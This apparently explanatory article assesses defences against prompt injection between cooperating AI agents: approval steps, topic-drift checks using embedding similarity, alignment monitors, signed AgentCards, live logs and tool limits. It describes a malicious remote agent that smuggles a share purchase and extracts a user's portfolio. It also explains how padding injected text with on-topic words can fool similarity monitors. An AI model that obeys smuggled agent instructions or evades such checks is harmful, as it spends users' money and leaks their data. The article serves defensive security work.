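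Asking the user to approve every message would have meant about eight requests during the leak. That is enough to risk approval fatigue, where users approve requests carelessly, which Louck and colleagues also wanted to avoid. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes counting a defence's approval requests as a rough measure of its usability. Asking once at the start of the conversation would be less tiring, but the user would have to decide before knowing what the remote agent would ask.

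### Why A2A's own approval state doesn't help

Version 1.0 of A2A has a task state called "auth-required", which looks like a ready-made version of this defence. A remote agent puts a task in this state when it needs a credential or a person's approval to continue, for example before restarting a company's payment service. The client then obtains the approval, refuses it, or passes the request further up the chain.

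This state covers actions the remote agent is about to take. In the share purchase, the client used its own trading function, so the research assistant, which was the remote agent, did not need to enter it.

The A2A project has since clarified the rules in a draft. According to AGNTCY, entering the state doesn't by itself authorise anything, and agents can't assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the same task. These limits on the remote agent are sensible, but the client's framework still has to control the client's own tools.

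### Checking that the conversation stays on topic

Unit 42 calls its second defence context grounding. At the start of a session, the client stores a task anchor, a statement of what the user wanted. It compares every instruction from the remote agent with this anchor and ends the session if one strays too far. Comparing each message with the original request, not just the previous message, makes it harder for an attacker to change the subject gradually.

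Unit 42 doesn't give an algorithm, a threshold or any test results. One simple way to do it would be with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. Software can compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) uses this score to compare prompts containing injections with clean versions of the same prompts.

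The following example uses made-up scores for the anchor "brief me on AI market news". The client ends the session if a message scores below the threshold.

| Message from the research assistant | Purpose | Score | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which AI companies to cover | Honest | 0.78 | Passes | Passes |
| Asks which AI stocks the user owns | Smuggled | 0.66 | Passes | Blocked |
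| Asks whether the user invests for the long term | Honest | 0.48 | Passes | Blocked |
| Asks which tools the assistant has | Smuggled | 0.35 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Orders the purchase of ten shares | Smuggled | 0.22 | Blocked | Blocked |

The lower threshold stops the share purchase but lets the question about the user's holdings through. The higher one blocks that question, but it also blocks an honest question about how the user invests, and the user never gets the news. No threshold can separate these two questions, because the smuggled one is closer to the topic than the honest one.

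A better score wouldn't fully solve this, because an honest news service might also ask which stocks the user owns, so that it can pick relevant stories.

On-topic questions are a realistic way to attack. In the *ConVerse* benchmark, Gomaa and colleagues designed about 66% of the 611 privacy attacks to seek information related to the user's task. In one, an estate agent's AI asks about the user's retirement plans, supposedly to find a home that suits an active lifestyle.

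Cosine similarity can also depend more on wording than on meaning. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested a deployed guard meant to detect when a rewrite changed an instruction's meaning. It caught none of 56 such changes. Replacing "withhold" with "administer" in an instruction about a study drug still gave a similarity of 0.96. Across the nine embedding set-ups tested, the best threshold also shifted by 0.11 to 0.56 depending on how many words the texts shared.

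The test sets were small, and detecting a change of meaning is a different task from detecting a change of topic. But the result suggests that an attacker could raise a smuggled instruction's score by filling it with words from the user's request.

### How well do smarter alignment checks work?

A developer could instead have a language model judge whether each message or action serves the user's request. Researchers have tested several such checks, with better results.

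*Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) tested AlignmentCheck, an open-source monitor that compares an agent's behaviour with what the user asked for. The test used more than 10,000 recorded runs from AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the monitor. AlignmentCheck caught 91.2% of the successful attacks, and 95.9% of its alarms were correct. However, it judged each run after the run had finished. A check at that point could alert the user to a share purchase but not prevent it.

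Their own monitor compares an agent's behaviour with a profile of its job, including its permitted tasks, tools and data. It caught slightly more attacks (93.3%), but only 75.9% of its alarms were correct. Such a profile may not suit Unit 42's victim, because buying shares is part of a financial assistant's normal job.

Checks that act during a task vary widely in effectiveness. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) tested them on agents that operate a computer through its screen. An older check, Task Shield, cut the attack success rate on one agent from 32% to 22%, while the new method, DeAction, cut it by more than 90% on every agent tested.

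Longer conversations are more likely to trigger a false alarm. The check in *AgentTracer* (2026) wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps, or 3.52%. If errors were independent and any flag ended the session, as Unit 42 proposes, about a quarter of legitimate eight-step conversations would end early. *AgentTracer* avoids some of these early endings by not treating a single flag as proof of an attack.

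Attackers can also adapt to a defence. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several existing defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The most successful attack against each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average when the attacks were fixed, and 41.8% when the attacker could revise them after seeing the results.

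They then trained models to reason, after each tool result, about whether the next action follows from the user's task. The training also rewarded models for completing that task, so they couldn't do well by refusing everything. Across six kinds of adaptive attack, the average attack success rate was 2.92% on one model and 3.75% on the other, and no kind reached 10%. This is the most encouraging result for Unit 42's idea, because the attacker controls the remote agent's words but not the user's original request.

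In these tests, the attacker wanted the agent to carry out a separate task, which is closer to the share purchase than to the leak. *AIRGuard* (2026) studies a system that checks an agent's authority before it acts. It reports that the main remaining problem is steps that appear to fit the task but exceed the user's authority. A friendly question about the user's portfolio is a good example.

An easier addition is to label everything that arrives over A2A as untrusted before the model reads it. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, found that similar labels made models markedly better at recognising malicious content.

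### Checking who published the AgentCard

Unit 42 also recommends that agents present verifiable credentials, such as signed AgentCards, before a session starts. A signature lets a client detect changes made to a card after its publisher signed it.

The method in A2A uses JSON Web Signature, a standard way to sign data:

1. The publisher puts the card into a canonical form, with its fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces. It leaves out the signature field and certain default values. Two copies of the same card then produce exactly the same text.
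2. The publisher signs this text with a private key, together with a short header that names the signing algorithm and the key.
3. The client finds the matching public key, either at an address given in the header or in its own store of trusted keys.
4. The client rebuilds the canonical form from the card it received and checks the signature against it. If anyone has changed the agent's address or skills, the check fails.

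A publisher doesn't have to sign its card, and a client should check at least one signature before trusting a card but isn't required to. In AG2, a framework for building agents, developers have to switch on signing and checking separately, according to AG2's *Card Signing*.

A valid signature proves who published the card only if the client can verify who owns the key. An attacker can create a key, sign their own card with it and put the key's address in the header. The signature will be valid but will show only that the card came from whoever holds that key. A client that accepts keys only from known companies avoids this problem, but it can work with fewer agents.

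Even a card signed by a well-known publisher wouldn't have stopped either of Unit 42's attacks. The research assistant could have had a correctly signed card describing it as a news service and still asked the same questions and given the same orders. The signature doesn't verify the skills listed on the card, a gap Lotfi and colleagues also identified, and it can't show how the agent will behave. Unit 42 acknowledges that this defence doesn't prevent someone from subverting a trusted agent.

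Signatures help at an earlier stage, by making it harder for an attacker to pass off an altered card as a known company's. They also help a client decide whom to block after an attack. But Unit 42 overstates their benefit when it says verified credentials create a "tamper-evident record of all interactions". The card's signature covers only the card, so a record of the conversation would need its own protection.

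### Showing users what the agent is doing

Unit 42's last defence is to show users the client agent's activity in real time, including its tool calls, its execution log and some indication of when a remote agent has sent instructions.

In the share purchase, a live log would have shown a call to buy_stock during a request for news. The user could easily see that this was wrong, but the order might go through before they could react. The log would help them report the trade and perhaps sell the shares, but without an approval step, it wouldn't prevent the purchase.

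If the log showed only that the two assistants were exchanging messages, the leak would look like normal work. To notice it, the user would have to read the messages and realise that a news service didn't need their portfolio or the assistant's tool schemas.

Few users seem likely to follow every exchange in such a log, since people delegate work partly so that they don't have to watch it. A better display might highlight only unusual events. Google recommends recording whether each action only reads data or changes something, and whether it involves sensitive data. An app could use the first label to make a share purchase stand out, but it would need the second to highlight the leak, which changed nothing in the user's account.

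Monitoring also has to cover the messages between agents. In *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark of privacy leaks in systems with several agents, output filters were 98% effective on the final output but had no effect on messages between agents. The same filters would not have flagged the news briefing that Unit 42's user received.

### Limiting the assistant's data and tools

The most dependable protection is to limit the harm the assistant can do if the attacker misleads it. Google recommends limiting an agent's powers to those relevant to the current request. In its example, which is close to Unit 42's scenario, an agent designed for research should not be able to modify financial accounts.

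For a news request, the framework could disable buy_stock and sell_stock before contacting the research assistant, so a smuggled order would fail however convincing it was. The framework could also start the exchange in a fresh context containing only the news request, and block access to the portfolio and profile. If the research assistant asked about the user's holdings, the financial assistant would have no information about them to reveal. It might still disclose its own instructions or tool schemas, unless a separate agent without them handled the exchange.

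The evidence for such limits is good. According to *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), a filter that checks whether tool calls fit the task cut successful attacks on AgentDojo by 88%. A prompt injection detector cut them by 86%, but it also reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, tested limits on conversations between agents, using the 864 attacks from *ConVerse*. Their system has two parts:

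- **A firewall for the user's data** makes personal information less specific before the assistant sees it. For example, it replaces a home address with "departing from the Paris area".
- **A firewall for incoming messages** converts the remote agent's text into a fixed set of fields, such as a hotel's price and star rating. Ordinary code checks each value, and the assistant never sees the original text. There is no field for an arbitrary request, so a smuggled instruction has nowhere to go.

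With GPT-5 as the assistant, the two firewalls reduced the success rate of privacy attacks from 84% to 10%, and the success rate of attacks seeking unwanted actions or choices from 60% to 3%. The assistant completed its tasks about as well as it did without them, and sometimes better.

The firewall for incoming messages would be difficult to use in Unit 42's scenario. Abdelnabi and colleagues note that fixed fields suit a narrow domain such as travel, but not a general search engine, which has to read free text. They wouldn't suit a news briefing either. The client could show the briefing directly to the user without letting the financial assistant read it, but the assistant then couldn't use the news in its advice. The firewall for the user's data doesn't have this limitation and addresses the leak more directly.

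The client's developer still has to decide which permissions each task needs, based on the user's request and before the remote agent can influence the decision. AGNTCY's current rules apply to an agent across all its tasks, and an A2A task has no structured statement of its purpose that software could use to work out the right permissions.

Some requests, such as researching a company and then buying its shares, also need the dangerous combination of outside information and the trading function. The developer could split the job, so that an agent without trading tools does the research and the user approves the exact order afterwards. A dishonest research agent could still recommend a bad investment, but it couldn't place the order itself.
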